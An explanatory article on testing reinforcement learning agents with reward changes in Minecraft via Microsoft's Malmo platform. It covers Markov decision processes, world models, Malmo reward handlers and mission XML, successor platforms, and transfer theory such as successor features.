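# Minecraft and the Malmo platform as a test of reward changes and lifelong learning in reinforcement learning agents

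## Reward, dynamics and transfer in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and a person decides what earns it. Much of the research takes place in video games, because games have consistent rules and an agent can fail in them thousands of times with little consequence.

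The Swedish studio Mojang released the full version of Minecraft in 2011, and the game has sold more than 425 million copies. Players move through a landscape of cubic blocks, which they can dig up, place elsewhere or craft into tools, and they have no required goal. Malmo, a research platform that Microsoft released in 2016, lets experimenters give an agent a goal by defining its reward, and lets them design the world it moves through.

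A researcher can train an agent in a Minecraft world until it does well, then change what earns reward without changing the world, and see how much of its earlier learning the agent can reuse. An agent that has learned how the world works should adapt faster than one that has learned only which actions to take.

### The Markov decision process

In a simple example, a stone causeway one block wide runs from west to east across a lake of lava. It has eleven free tiles, and the agent starts on the middle one. A gold block closes the east end and an iron block closes the west end. At each step the agent moves one tile north, south, east or west. Moving north or south drops it into the lava. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent falls into the lava or touches either metal block. The agent receives a reward of 1 for touching the gold block and 0 for everything else.

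Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six parts:

- the states $S$, here the agent's possible positions;
- the actions $A$, here the four moves;
- the dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the number that the agent receives for that step;
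- the distribution of starting states, here always the middle tile;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. On the causeway the best policy is to go east from every tile. How good is that, measured from the start? The agent touches gold on its sixth step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the payment of 1 shrinks five times and is worth $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A value function stores estimates of this kind. It may hold one number for each state, or one for each pair of state and action, which researchers usually write as $Q$. For a policy $\pi$ it satisfies the Bellman equation:

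$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the dynamics produce and $a'$ is the action that the policy then selects. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. From the middle tile, going east has a value of 0.59. Going west has a value of 0.48 if the agent then turns around, because the detour adds two steps. Going north or south has a value of 0.

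### World models, and doing without them

A world model is a learned predictor of the dynamics. For the causeway, a table with 44 entries is enough, one for each of the four actions on each of the eleven tiles. Twenty-two entries lead into lava, twenty lead to a neighbouring tile, one leads to the gold block and one to the iron block. An agent can fill in the table by counting outcomes. If it has stepped east from a tile twenty times and reached the next tile nineteen times, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.95.

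Tables do not scale to a game that the agent sees as a stream of images. The usual method for such games is to compress each image into a short code and predict the next code instead of the next image. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) uses "world model" for systems of this type, such as the Dreamer family of agents. In a wider sense, the term also covers the table of 44 entries.

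A model-based agent learns a model of the world and commonly uses it in one of two ways. It can plan by trying out many sequences of actions inside the model, adding up the rewards each would collect, carrying out the first action of the best sequence, and then planning again from the resulting state. Or it can generate imagined experience from the model and train a policy on that. Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that also store a policy or value function covering all states, which excludes agents that only plan. When the reward changes, an agent that only plans has no stored policy to become outdated, while an agent trained on imagined experience has to retrain its policy, although it can do much of that without acting in the real environment.

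A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from its real steps. As Jeen points out, model-free methods do encode the dynamics, but only implicitly. The value of 0.59 for the middle tile reflects both a distance of six steps and a reward of 1, and the agent cannot separate the two from that number alone.

### Changing the reward and nothing else

If the reward moves from gold to iron, touching gold still ends the episode but earns no reward. This changes the rewards for gold and iron but not the causeway.

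When the reward moves from gold to iron, all 44 entries of the world model remain true, but the old policy is wrong on every tile. An agent that follows it walks east to the gold and collects 0, when it should now walk west to the iron. The old value function is wrong on every tile except the middle one, which is still worth 0.59. The tile beside the gold block falls from 1 to 0.35, because iron is eleven steps away, and the tile beside the iron block rises from 0.35 to 1. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that a difference in reward or dynamics in only a few states can change values everywhere, since a state's value includes all the rewards that follow.

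So the prediction that the model-based agent will adapt faster looks safe. It needs some qualification, though.

How the agent learns of the reward change affects what an experiment measures. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is, strictly speaking, also part of the model, although it is usually easier to learn than the dynamics because it adds only one number to predict. Many researchers give the agent the true reward function instead of having it learn one. An agent with a complete world model that receives the new rule can plan a route to the iron block before taking a step. If it has to discover the rule for itself, it must first touch the iron block, and even with the most accurate map of the causeway it has no particular reason to go there. Experiments that supply the new rule therefore measure planning, while those that withhold it measure a mix of planning and exploration.

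A world model may also lack data where the new task needs it, because the old reward shaped the experience the model learned from. An agent that found the gold early and kept returning to it may have visited the western tiles only a handful of times, leaving its table nearly blank there. Learned models contain errors too, and Moerland and colleagues report that agents relying on them tend to need less data but end up with a lower final score than model-free ones.

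The model-free agent also keeps some useful knowledge when the reward changes. Moving north or south is bad under both the old and new rewards, so what it learned about those moves still applies. If the agent works from images, the parts of its network that respond to lava also remain useful. Fast adaptation alone is therefore weak evidence of a world model. An agent's adaptation should be compared with that of a suitable model-free agent and that of an agent that starts from scratch.

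Experiments that change the reward predate Malmo by two decades. In the earliest one that Moerland and colleagues cite, Atkeson and Santamaria (1997) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright and changed the reward after 100 trials. Their model-based learner adapted much faster than their model-free one and needed less new data.

### Four ways in which two tasks can differ

Transfer occurs when earlier learning affects performance or learning speed in a later task. Rusu and colleagues call transfer positive when it helps, for example by letting the agent learn the new task with fewer resources than it would need from scratch. The expected benefit depends on how the two tasks differ, and reward is only one possible difference. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts 55 test environments by what varies between the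 tasks in each. Many environments vary more than one thing, so the counts in the third column add up to more than 55.

| What differs | On the causeway | Environments that vary it | Environments that vary it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Iron pays instead of gold | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics | Ice replaces stone, and a step may slide the agent two tiles | 19 | 1 |
| Appearance | New textures recolour every block | 29 | 10 |
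| Starting conditions | The agent starts beside the iron block | 42 | 9 |

None of the 55 environments varies the reward alone, hence the zero in the last column. Malmo is listed as varying reward and starting conditions together, but this describes the tasks people had built, and an experimenter could still hold one of the two fixed. Kirk and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the imbalance: rearranging or repainting a world is easy, whereas if the reward varies, the designer must decide how the agent will find out what the current goal is.

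Appearance needs its own row because a Minecraft agent usually receives a picture of the world rather than its full state. Different states can look the same, and a change of textures can alter the picture without altering the state. Formally, an observation function determines what the agent sees in each state.

The boundary between dynamics and starting conditions is less clear than it looks in the table. In Minecraft the blocks are part of the state, since a player can move them. A newly generated landscape is therefore a new starting state under the same rules, and lava still burns. But for the agent whose world model is a table of positions, a bend in the causeway changes the dynamics, because it makes some of the model's 44 entries false. An agent that had learned "lava next to stone is dangerous wherever it lies" would not have this problem.

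Success under any of these changes is usually called "generalisation", a word that causes much confusion. Kirk and colleagues argue that it names a class of problems rather than a single ability, and that a method which improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. Jeen uses the example of a smart thermostat to distinguish two kinds of generalisation, and an agent could manage either one but fail at the other. An agent that trains with a target of 22°C and then faces a target of 18°C in the same building needs task generalisation. If the target stays at 22°C but the agent moves from a block of flats to an office, it needs dynamics generalisation.

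The word also does not specify how much practice the agent gets on the new task. Jeen studies the zero-shot case, as do Kirk and colleagues. In this case, the agent gets no training on the new task before its performance is measured. An experiment on speed of adaptation allows that training and measures how much the agent needs.

### From one change to a lifetime of them

Lifelong learning extends the question from two tasks to many. Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, credit their definition to *Lifelong Machine Learning Systems* by Silver, Yang and Li (2013). On this definition a lifelong learning system keeps learning tasks, from one or more domains, over the course of a lifetime, and it has to meet three requirements:

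1. It retains the knowledge it has learned.
2. It selectively transfers that knowledge to new tasks.
3. It makes retention and transfer work together effectively and efficiently.

The original paper's formal definition covers only retention and use. The paper lists the three points separately, as "essential" elements drawn from earlier work, but the substance is the same.

Silver and colleagues say that storing new knowledge should not make older knowledge less accurate, and ideally should improve it. Prior knowledge should preferably never leave the system worse at a new task than it would be if it learned from the new training examples alone, so transfer has to be selective. They include the third requirement because a system may store knowledge in one form and use it in another. For instance, it might keep a finished solution to an old task and later use it to generate practice examples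 while learning a related task.

Tessler and colleagues think Minecraft suits this programme because its tasks break into reusable parts. An agent that has learned to chop trees and cut boards for a house can reuse those skills to build a small city. A skill here is a learned policy for a sub-task that a higher-level controller can call as if it were one long action.

"Continual learning" means much the same as "lifelong learning". *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one field, although work labelled "lifelong" tends to stress quick adaptation and work labelled "continual" tends to stress avoiding forgetting, the loss of performance on old tasks after training on new ones. In the most general formulation, every part of the decision process may change at any moment. Benchmarks usually simplify this to a sequence of separate tasks,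 each with constant rules, in which the states and actions stay the same and often only the reward and the dynamics vary. The causeway example is simpler still, with just two tasks that differ only in whether the agent is rewarded for gold or iron.

A single switch of that kind tests transfer but not retention. To test retention, the experimenter has to move the reward back to gold and measure how quickly the agent recovers. Even then, it is not obvious what the agent should have kept. The best policies for gold and iron require different actions on every tile, so an agent with one policy and no information about which block is currently rewarded cannot keep both, and it is right to give up the old policy when the reward changes. The same 44 entries of the world model serve both tasks, so an agent that loses them while learning to walk west has forgotten them unnecessarily.

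This smallest case is still far from full lifelong learning. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties that they consider desirable in an agent that learns throughout one unbroken lifetime. One is the ability to acquire reusable knowledge and skills without relying on the reward that later makes them useful. They know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten in a single agent. Their target setting also excludes resets to a starting position and outside signals that the task has changed, both of which most experiments depend on. In that setting, an agent on the causeway would have to infer from the missing reward alone that gold was no longer rewarded.

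## How Malmo lets a researcher change the reward

Malmo keeps the reward separate from the world, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. This lets researchers use a full 3D game to test a switch like the one on the causeway.

A team at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, built the platform, with Katja Hofmann leading the project and Matthew Johnson leading the software development. After a private preview for a small group of computer scientists, *Project Malmo, which lets researchers use Minecraft for AI research, makes public debut* (Microsoft, 2016) announced an open-source release that July. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) describes the platform as meant for fundamental research on flexible agents that learn to solve many kinds of task. Lifelong learning is among the stated aims. In *Project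 Malmo* (2016), Microsoft Research asks how to develop an AI that learns transferable skills throughout its existence and applies them to new problems. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who took part in the preview, welcomed a shared testing ground because results are hard to compare when researchers each build their own tests.

### The mod, the agent program and the mission file

Malmo consists of a mod, an add-on that runs inside the Java version of Minecraft, and code that connects the mod to a separate agent program. Researchers can write the agent program in most popular programming languages. The program sends commands such as "move 1" or "turn -0.5", and the mod returns observations and rewards. Minecraft advances in ticks, normally 20 per second. At each tick the mod returns a reward, which is 0 if nothing has happened since the previous tick.

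The experimenter chooses whether the agent receives video, the names of nearby blocks, its own position, or a combination of these. Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial* says that reading the names of nearby blocks "arguably constitutes cheating", since the goal is an agent that decides from what it sees. The shortcut is still useful for testing reward changes because it keeps vision problems from affecting the result.

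Before each episode, the agent program sends Minecraft a mission, Malmo's name for a task. The mission is an XML file, a text file of nested, labelled entries. Its server section sets the terrain, any structures to draw on it, the time of day and the weather. Its agent section sets the starting position, the observations, the permitted commands, the rewards and the conditions that end the episode. Each reward has its own entry, so a researcher can change the reward by editing a line or two.

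### Reward handlers

A reward handler is a mission component that gives the agent a reward for a named event. Version 0.30 of Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation*, the formal list of what a mission may contain, includes eleven reward handlers. The six below cover most navigation and gathering tasks.

| Handler | When it pays | Settings besides the amount |
|---|---|---|
| `RewardForTouchingBlockType` | The agent touches a given type of block | How often it pays, and a cooldown |
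| `RewardForCollectingItem` | The agent picks up a given item | None that matter here |
| `RewardForDiscardingItem` | The agent drops a given item | None that matter here |
| `RewardForReachingPosition` | The agent comes within a set distance of a point | The distance, and whether it pays only once (by default it does) |
| `RewardForSendingCommand` | The agent sends any command | None that matter here (the default amount is −1) |
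| `RewardForMissionEnd` | The mission ends for a given reason | A separate amount for death (0 by default) |

Rewards can be negative, and a mission can combine several reward handlers. One exercise in Microsoft's tutorial gives a reward of 100 for reaching a blue block, −100 for falling into lava and −1 for every command. An agent that reaches the blue block in 15 commands therefore scores 85.

The touching handler has a `behaviour` option with four values. Suppose a gold block is worth 1 and the agent stands on it for ten seconds. The agent earns 1 in total under either `onceOnly` or `oncePerBlock`, the default. These two differ only when the agent touches more than one gold block, so touching three earns 1 under `onceOnly` and 3 under `oncePerBlock`. Under `oncePerTimeSpan`, the handler gives the reward again after a cooldown, which is 1,000 milliseconds by default, so the agent earns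 about 10 in ten seconds. Under `constant`, it could earn about 200, because it gets the reward on every tick. Changing this option alone changes the reward function and probably the best policy too, since an agent under `constant` should find one gold block and stay there.

Every reward handler also has a `dimension` attribute, which assigns its rewards to a numbered channel (0 by default). Malmo adds up the rewards on each channel and, as Microsoft's *malmo::TimestampedReward Class Reference* shows, delivers one value per channel with a time stamp. Microsoft's *Mission Structure*, a guide to writing new handlers, gives the example of one channel for reaching goals and another for defeating enemies.

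Separate channels allow a reward change that leaves the mission file alone. If channel 0 records gold and channel 1 records diamond, the agent program can compute its reward as

$$r = w_0 r_0 + w_1 r_1$$

and switch the weights $(w_0, w_1)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. There is a catch. A mission can use each handler only once per agent, according to the mission part of Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation*, and the `dimension` attribute applies to the whole handler. Touching gold and touching diamond would therefore share a channel. The experimenter can get round this by paying for gold through the touching handler and for diamond through the position handler, with the coordinates of the diamond block.

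### Two missions that differ in two numbers

The causeway from the previous section is easy to build in Malmo. Here a diamond block replaces the iron one. These are the two main sections of the mission file, without the header and title that surround them:

```xml
<ServerSection>
  <ServerInitialConditions>
    <Time>
      <StartTime>6000</StartTime>
      <AllowPassageOfTime>false</AllowPassageOfTime>
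    </Time>
    <Weather>clear</Weather>
    <AllowSpawning>false</AllowSpawning>
  </ServerInitialConditions>
  <ServerHandlers>
    <FlatWorldGenerator generatorString="3;7,45*1;1;"
                        seed="7" forceReset="true"/>
    <DrawingDecorator>
      <DrawCuboid x1="-7" y1="45" z1="-1"
                  x2="7" y2="45" z2="1" type="lava"/>
      <DrawCuboid x1="-5" y1="45" z1="0"
                  x2="5" y2="45" z2="0" type="stone"/>
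      <DrawBlock x="6" y="45" z="0" type="gold_block"/>
      <DrawBlock x="-6" y="45" z="0" type="diamond_block"/>
    </DrawingDecorator>
  </ServerHandlers>
</ServerSection>
<AgentSection mode="Survival">
  <Name>Walker</Name>
  <AgentStart>
    <Placement x="0.5" y="46" z="0.5" yaw="-90"/>
  </AgentStart>
  <AgentHandlers>
    <ObservationFromDiscreteCell/>
    <DiscreteMovementCommands>
      <ModifierList type="allow-list">
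        <command>movenorth</command>
        <command>moveeast</command>
        <command>movesouth</command>
        <command>movewest</command>
      </ModifierList>
    </DiscreteMovementCommands>
    <RewardForTouchingBlockType>
      <Block type="gold_block" reward="1"/>
      <Block type="diamond_block" reward="0"/>
    </RewardForTouchingBlockType>
    <AgentQuitFromTouchingBlockType>
      <Block type="gold_block"/>
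      <Block type="diamond_block"/>
      <Block type="lava"/>
    </AgentQuitFromTouchingBlockType>
  </AgentHandlers>
</AgentSection>
```

The generator makes a flat plain of stone. The drawing instructions cut a strip of lava into it, lay eleven stone tiles along the middle, and put a gold block at the east end and a diamond block at the west end, level with the path. The agent starts on the middle tile and reaches the gold on its sixth step east. For the second mission, the experimenter swaps the two blocks' rewards, 1 and 0, in the reward handler and changes nothing else. The blocks are equally far from the start, so the two tasks are equally hard.

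The weather, time of day and world seed can also affect a mission. Minecraft's weather is random by default and, according to Microsoft's tutorial, affects visibility and the player's traction, so rain in only one of the missions would change both the appearance and the dynamics. A Minecraft day lasts 20 minutes, and nightfall changes the light and brings out hostile creatures. The seed has little effect on a flat plain, but in ordinary generated terrain it determines where the hills and caves are. The schema leaves the seed blank by default.

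The `forceReset` setting deals with block changes that can carry over from one mission to the next. Building a world is slow, so Malmo reuses the existing one when a new mission has the same world requirements. Two missions that differ only in reward therefore share a world. The agent on the causeway cannot dig, but an agent with a pickaxe might remove the gold block in the first mission and leave a hole there for the second.

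Even with identical files, the time an agent takes to choose each action can affect its results. Malmo also offers continuous commands, where "move 1" keeps the agent walking until another command changes it, and Minecraft keeps running while the agent computes. Ten ticks pass while a model-based agent plans for half a second before each decision, compared with one tick for a model-free agent that responds in a twentieth of a second. The two agents would face different dynamics in the same mission, which could distort the comparison between them. The example avoids most of this problem by using discrete commands, which move the agent exactly one block at a time.

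### Ending the episode on the rewarded block

Both missions above end when the agent reaches gold, diamond or lava. Ending each mission at its own goal, with gold in the first quit handler and diamond in the second, would be more natural but would change the dynamics along with the reward.

In the first mission, the agent could step onto the diamond block and walk back off it, but in the second that step would end the episode. An agent that had learned a perfect world model in the first mission would therefore have two false entries in its table, one for the step onto gold and one for the step onto diamond. It would also have no entries for walking off the gold block, because it had never been able to do so.

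On the causeway these errors do little harm, because the path to the diamond leads away from the gold. If the gold block lay on the only path to the diamond, the agent's model would predict that every episode ends there. The agent would then find no route to the diamond, even though the new rules would let it walk across the gold. It would adapt slowly because the experimenter had changed the dynamics and made its model wrong. An observer who missed this might conclude that a world model is of little use when the reward changes.

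The experimenter can fix this in two simple ways. One is to list every candidate block in the quit handler of both missions, as above. The other is to list none of them and end the episode after a fixed number of commands, using a separate Malmo handler. The second method lets the agent touch the same block more than once, which creates another problem.

### Rewards that depend on the past

With gold and diamond removed from the quit handler, the agent steps onto the gold and earns 1. When it steps back west and returns, the second visit earns 0 under the default setting, `oncePerBlock`. The agent observes the same tile and takes the same action both times, but the reward depends on whether it has already touched the block, which its observation does not show.

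A one-time reward is not a function of the state that the agent sees, so the Markov property from the previous section fails. Suppose the gold gives a reward of 1 only on the first visit, and the agent steps onto it four times in every episode. If the agent learns the reward by averaging, it will estimate 0.25, which is too low for the first visit and too high for the other three. The cooldown option causes a similar problem because it makes the reward depend on a timer that the agent cannot see. Both the touching handler and the position handler give their reward only once by default.

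The agent program can solve the problem by recording which of the two blocks the agent has visited and adding that record to the observation. With one yes-or-no entry for the gold block, another for the diamond block and 13 places to stand, there are at most 52 combinations of position and history. Both missions should include both entries, because if the first recorded only visits to the gold and the second only visits to the diamond, the observation would change together with the reward. Another option is to reward collecting items instead of touching blocks, since a collected item disappears from the ground and appears in the agent's inventory, which Malmo can report.

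Both difficulties appear in an example from MineRL, a later platform that reuses Malmo's handlers. In MineRL's tutorial *Creating A Custom Environment*, an agent starts high in the air with a bucket of water, and must break its fall with the water and then mine a gold block. It earns a reward of 50 for touching the gold, with `behaviour` set to `onceOnly`, and the episode ends when a gold block enters its inventory. This is sensible for a tutorial, but an experimenter who made a second task by replacing "gold" with "diamond" throughout would change both the reward and the ending.

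### Speed, age and the layers underneath

At the normal 20 ticks per second, an agent that acts on every tick takes about 14 hours to complete a million steps and almost three days to complete five million. Reinforcement learning often needs more steps than that, and a study of transfer has to repeat the training for several agents and random seeds. Microsoft's 2016 release therefore included "overclocking", which runs the game faster. The mission file sets the length of a tick, normally 50 milliseconds, and the schema accepts any whole number down to 1, although the computer still has to simulate and draw the world in that time. Faster ticks also make the timing problem worse, because at 10 milliseconds per tick, an agent that needs 50 milliseconds to choose an action lets five ticks go by instead of one.

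The other usual remedy is to run many copies at once, but each copy of Minecraft uses a lot of memory. *MineLand* (2024), which presents a rival simulator, measured Malmo's memory use on a desktop computer at 3.5 gigabytes with one agent and 18.6 gigabytes with eight. The rival simulator needed a little over a third as much for eight agents. Malmo also requires a desktop environment because Minecraft has to open a window and draw in it, which is awkward on the remote servers that researchers often use for training.

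MOSAIC, a third-party platform that still offers Malmo missions, lists the Minecraft version as 1.11.2 in its documentation, *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*. That version dates from December 2016. A test of reward changes with lava and gold needs none of the features Mojang has added since, so the greater risk is that the surrounding software stops working on current machines.

Microsoft appears to have finished with Malmo. The project page has no notice of closure, but its metadata label the project "complete", and the newest competition listed there is from 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, holds a copy of the code repository's GitHub record from April 2025, which lists 171 open issues and a last upload of code in December 2023. Microsoft had not formally archived the repository by then. Another index, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, dates the last upload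 to October 2023 and lists nothing newer as of June 2026. Malmo is still free to download and modify, but users should expect to fix problems themselves.

### What later platforms kept and changed

According to *MineLand*, Malmo is the foundation of most popular Minecraft research platforms, including MineDojo and version 0.4 of MineRL. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) focused mainly on human demonstrations. They collected more than 60 million state-action pairs from people playing Minecraft, so that agents could begin from human play instead of random trial and error. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) said entrants in the competition built on these data would receive a wrapper for Gym, then the standard interface for reinforcement learning. In Gym, the agent program submits one action at a time and gets back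 an observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.

Malmo's handlers remain in MineRL as Python classes that generate Malmo-style XML. MineRL describes its handler for collected items as "the standard malmo reward", and the handler for touching a block has kept its old name. MineRL also offers a reward for getting closer to a compass target and can end an episode when the agent crafts or possesses an item. An experimenter can therefore build the two-mission test in MineRL in much the same way, with the same care over endings and once-only rewards. *Environment Handlers*, part of MineRL's documentation, notes that a newly equipped item typically does not show in the agent's observations until two steps later, because of a limitation in Malmo. BASALT, a later MineRL competition, had no programmed reward.

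In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, decided against using MineRL, which depends on Malmo, which in turn depends on Minecraft and its own dependencies. Minecraft is closed source, so programmers have to decompile it before they can modify it, and EleutherAI noted that the original Malmo had not been updated for about five years. (The uploads of late 2023 don't necessarily contradict this, since they may have been small corrections.) The group built its own platform, Minetester, on Minetest, an open-source engine for block worlds that has since been renamed Luanti. Minetester keeps the game and the agent in lockstep, which removes the timing problem described above. It also lets the experimenter write the reward as ordinary code, whereas Malmo has a fixed list of handlers. In EleutherAI's example, a short script gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent digs a block whose name contains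 "tree".

These advantages matter for a test of reward changes, because an experimenter who can read all the code can check that nothing else has changed. Minetester could not yet record human play when EleutherAI described it, so it had nothing to match MineRL's demonstrations. An open engine also does not make learning easier. EleutherAI found that a standard model-free method could not learn even to break wood without help, so the group restricted its actions, held down the digging command and added rewards for jumping, being near a tree and having a tree in view. If the task later changes from wood to stone, the experimenter must also decide which of these extra rewards to change, and how quickly the agent adapts will partly depend on those choices.

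Other researchers replaced the 3D world with Crafter, a two-dimensional grid game that keeps Minecraft's main activities of gathering, crafting, building, fighting and surviving. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, criticizes Minecraft as slow, awkward to run and lacking a clear measure of success. Crafter has 22 defined achievements, and a standard training run takes five million steps and produces results within hours. *CrafterDojo* (2025) adds that researchers have limited access to the full state of a Minecraft world and often need substantial engineering work to modify it. Easier access to the state lets an experimenter confirm that two tasks share the same world.

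Craftax is a rewrite of Crafter in JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of the game in parallel on a graphics processor. This makes it practical to do training runs that would take far too long in Minecraft. Rewards still need care in both games. Crafter's standard reward counts each achievement only the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode, so it depends on the past, as with Malmo's `onceOnly` setting.

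## What theory says a change of reward can reveal

When only the reward changes, a learned model of the dynamics stays correct, so a model-based agent should adapt faster than a model-free one. This argument holds exactly in a tiny world where the model is perfect. In larger worlds, it depends on how much error the model can have before its plans fail, and on whether an agent trained on one reward learned the parts of the world that matter for another.

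### Five cells in a row

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step, and the episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9. At first, entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0. Once the agent has learned to go right, the experimenter moves the reward to cell 1 and tells the agent.

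A planner with a correct model tries out sequences of moves in that model. Moving left twice from cell 3 earns 0 and then 1, so "left" from cell 3 is worth 0.9. Moving right first and then turning back takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, so the planner goes left at once.

Q-learning is a standard model-free method that stores one value for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves the stored value towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

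$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The table cannot record that the reward is now in cell 1, so it still holds 0.9 for "right" and 0.73 for "left". With $\alpha = 1$, the agent walks right in its first episode, receives no reward, and cuts the value of the final step from 1 to 0. In the second episode it turns back at cell 4 and from then on moves among cells 2, 3 and 4. The outdated values of the steps between those cells shrink with each update but never reach 0, while the value of stepping from cell 2 into cell 1 is 0 because that step gave no reward before the change. The agent therefore finds the reward only if it sometimes acts at random.

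### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for exactly this case, in which the reward changes and the dynamics do not. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

In the five cells, the first feature is 1 when the agent enters cell 1, and the second is 1 when it enters cell 5. The weights $w$ change from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Malmo's two-channel reward has the same form, with the channels as features.

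The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} \phi_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Successor features, $\psi$, satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward, so any method that learns values can learn them. When the reward changes, the agent multiplies its stored $\psi$ by the new reward weights to get the value of its old policy under the new reward, without taking any more steps in the environment.

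But it is still the value of the old policy. After a step left from cell 3, an agent following the go-right policy turns round and walks to cell 5. It never enters cell 1, so the new value of both actions in cell 3 is 0. If the agent breaks ties at random, it reaches cell 1 in two episodes out of three. That is a little better than the one in two it would get by always moving at random, because the stored prediction for stepping left from cell 2 includes entering cell 1.

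| Agent, after learning of the new reward | Value of "left" in cell 3 | Value of "right" in cell 3 | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a correct model | 0.90 | 0.73 | Left |
| Successor features of the go-right policy | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| The same, if the old policy went left one step in ten | 0.098 | 0.001 | Left |
| Successor features of both a go-right and a go-left policy | 0.90 | 0.73 | Left |
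| Q-learner | 0.73 | 0.90 | Right |

The third row shows that a little randomness in the old policy would have prevented the failure. The agent would have reached cell 1 now and then, and its stored predictions would rank "left" above "right". The value of 0.098 is far too low, but the agent needs only the ranking to choose correctly. The low value matters when another reward is available. If cell 5 still gives a reward of 0.5 after the change, the agent values "right" at 0.44 and "left" at 0.41, so it keeps walking right for half the reward it could have had. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) demonstrates the same problem in a small maze, where an agent of this type ignored a large new reward in a corner that its old policy rarely reached.

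The fourth row uses generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps the successor features of several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and picks the action that looks best under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} \max_{i} \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, to within $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$. It can be better than all of them because it can take the action of one stored policy in one state and of another elsewhere. An agent that had once learned to go left for some other task would therefore solve the new one immediately.

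A further theorem limits how much the agent loses compared with the best policy for the new task. If $d$ is the distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights among the earlier tasks, then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\,(d\,\phi_{\max} + \epsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The theorem formalizes the intuition that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one. The bound is useful for small changes in reward, such as when prices drift in a factory that keeps making the same goods. When the reward moves from one end of the five cells to the other, the distance between the old and new weights is 1.41 and the bound is 28, which is uninformative because no agent in that world can lose more than 1.

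Successor features also require a feature for whatever the new task rewards. If an agent's only feature is "entered cell 5", no weight on that feature can represent a reward in cell 1. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) relaxes this condition with guarantees for rewards that the features cannot reproduce exactly, but these guarantees do not give the agent knowledge of an event it never tracked.

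### When one model serves every reward

The planner in the five cells had a perfect model. The simulation lemma shows what happens when the model contains errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh (2002), and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for discounted rewards. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the reward for any state and action. Let $\epsilon_P$ be the largest error in the dynamics, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states. Then for any policy $\pi$, the value in the model $\hat{M}$ and the value in the real world $M$ differ by at most

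$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, V_{\max}\, \epsilon_P\right)$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. If the agent knows the new reward, $\epsilon_R$ is 0 and only the second term remains. That term depends on the reward only through its maximum size, so a model that is accurate in every state and for every action supports planning for any reward. When the agent plans with the model, it may overestimate the value of the plan it picks by up to $B$ and underestimate the value of the best plan by up to $B$, so it loses at most $2B$.

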